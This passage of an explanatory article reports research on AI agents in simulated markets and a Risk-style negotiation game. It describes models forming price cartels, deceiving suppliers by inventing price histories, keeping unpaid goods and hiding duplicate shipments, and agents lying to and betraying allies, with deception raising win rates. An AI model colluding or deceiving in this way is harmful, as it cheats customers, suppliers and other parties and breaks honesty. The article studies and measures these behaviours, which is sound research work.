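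Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results as observations rather than a sound basis for ranking the models. The models also knew they were in a simulation, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

Collusion has varied widely between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. By late September, none of the three newer models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on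 Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded, though the Arena results came from only four games.

All three of these newer models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. An agent can therefore refuse to collude with competitors and still cheat its suppliers. Two sellers can also fix prices while being honest with each other. A rule against lying would have stopped the invented price histories, but stopping a cartel would require a separate rule.

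### Alliances against a third player

A price pact harms customers, whereas the deals in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) harm other negotiators. Four players compete for territory in a game based on Risk. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to succeed wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and can send troops to support another player. Nothing enforces the agreements they make.

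Since only one player can win, an alliance can only improve its members' chances at the other players' expense. In one game between AI agents, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, it persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, but Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and kept receiving its support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

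O'Neill and colleagues measured how much negotiation was worth by changing one agent's instructions or options across 162 starting positions. The agents came from a pool of six models made by Google, xAI and OpenAI.

| Change to the agent | Games won |
| --- | --- |
| none | 22.2% |
| no negotiation | 12.3% |
| told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| told to negotiate aggressively | 30.9% |
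| told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The fall to 16.7 percent could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. An agent that couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often, so cooperation helped the player who used it. When instructed to deceive, the agent sent a deceptive message in 83 percent of negotiations, up from 21 percent. It still kept 62 percent of its agreements, down from 71 percent, presumably because allies are useful until the end of the game.

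Human players also did well without being especially good partners. In 82 games with one person and three AI opponents, people won 41.5 percent, about the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won from the same positions. People kept 65 percent of their agreements, while Gemini kept 78 percent. People promised to send troops in about one of every 16 deals, and Gemini in about one of every two.

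The rules make one player's win everyone else's loss, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary trade, where a deal can benefit both parties and harm nobody. They are more relevant to takeover battles, elections and other contests with a single winner. In such a contest, concern for an ally can harm other players. If Blue's agent had given Yellow's success the same weight as its own, it would have had even more reason to attack Green.
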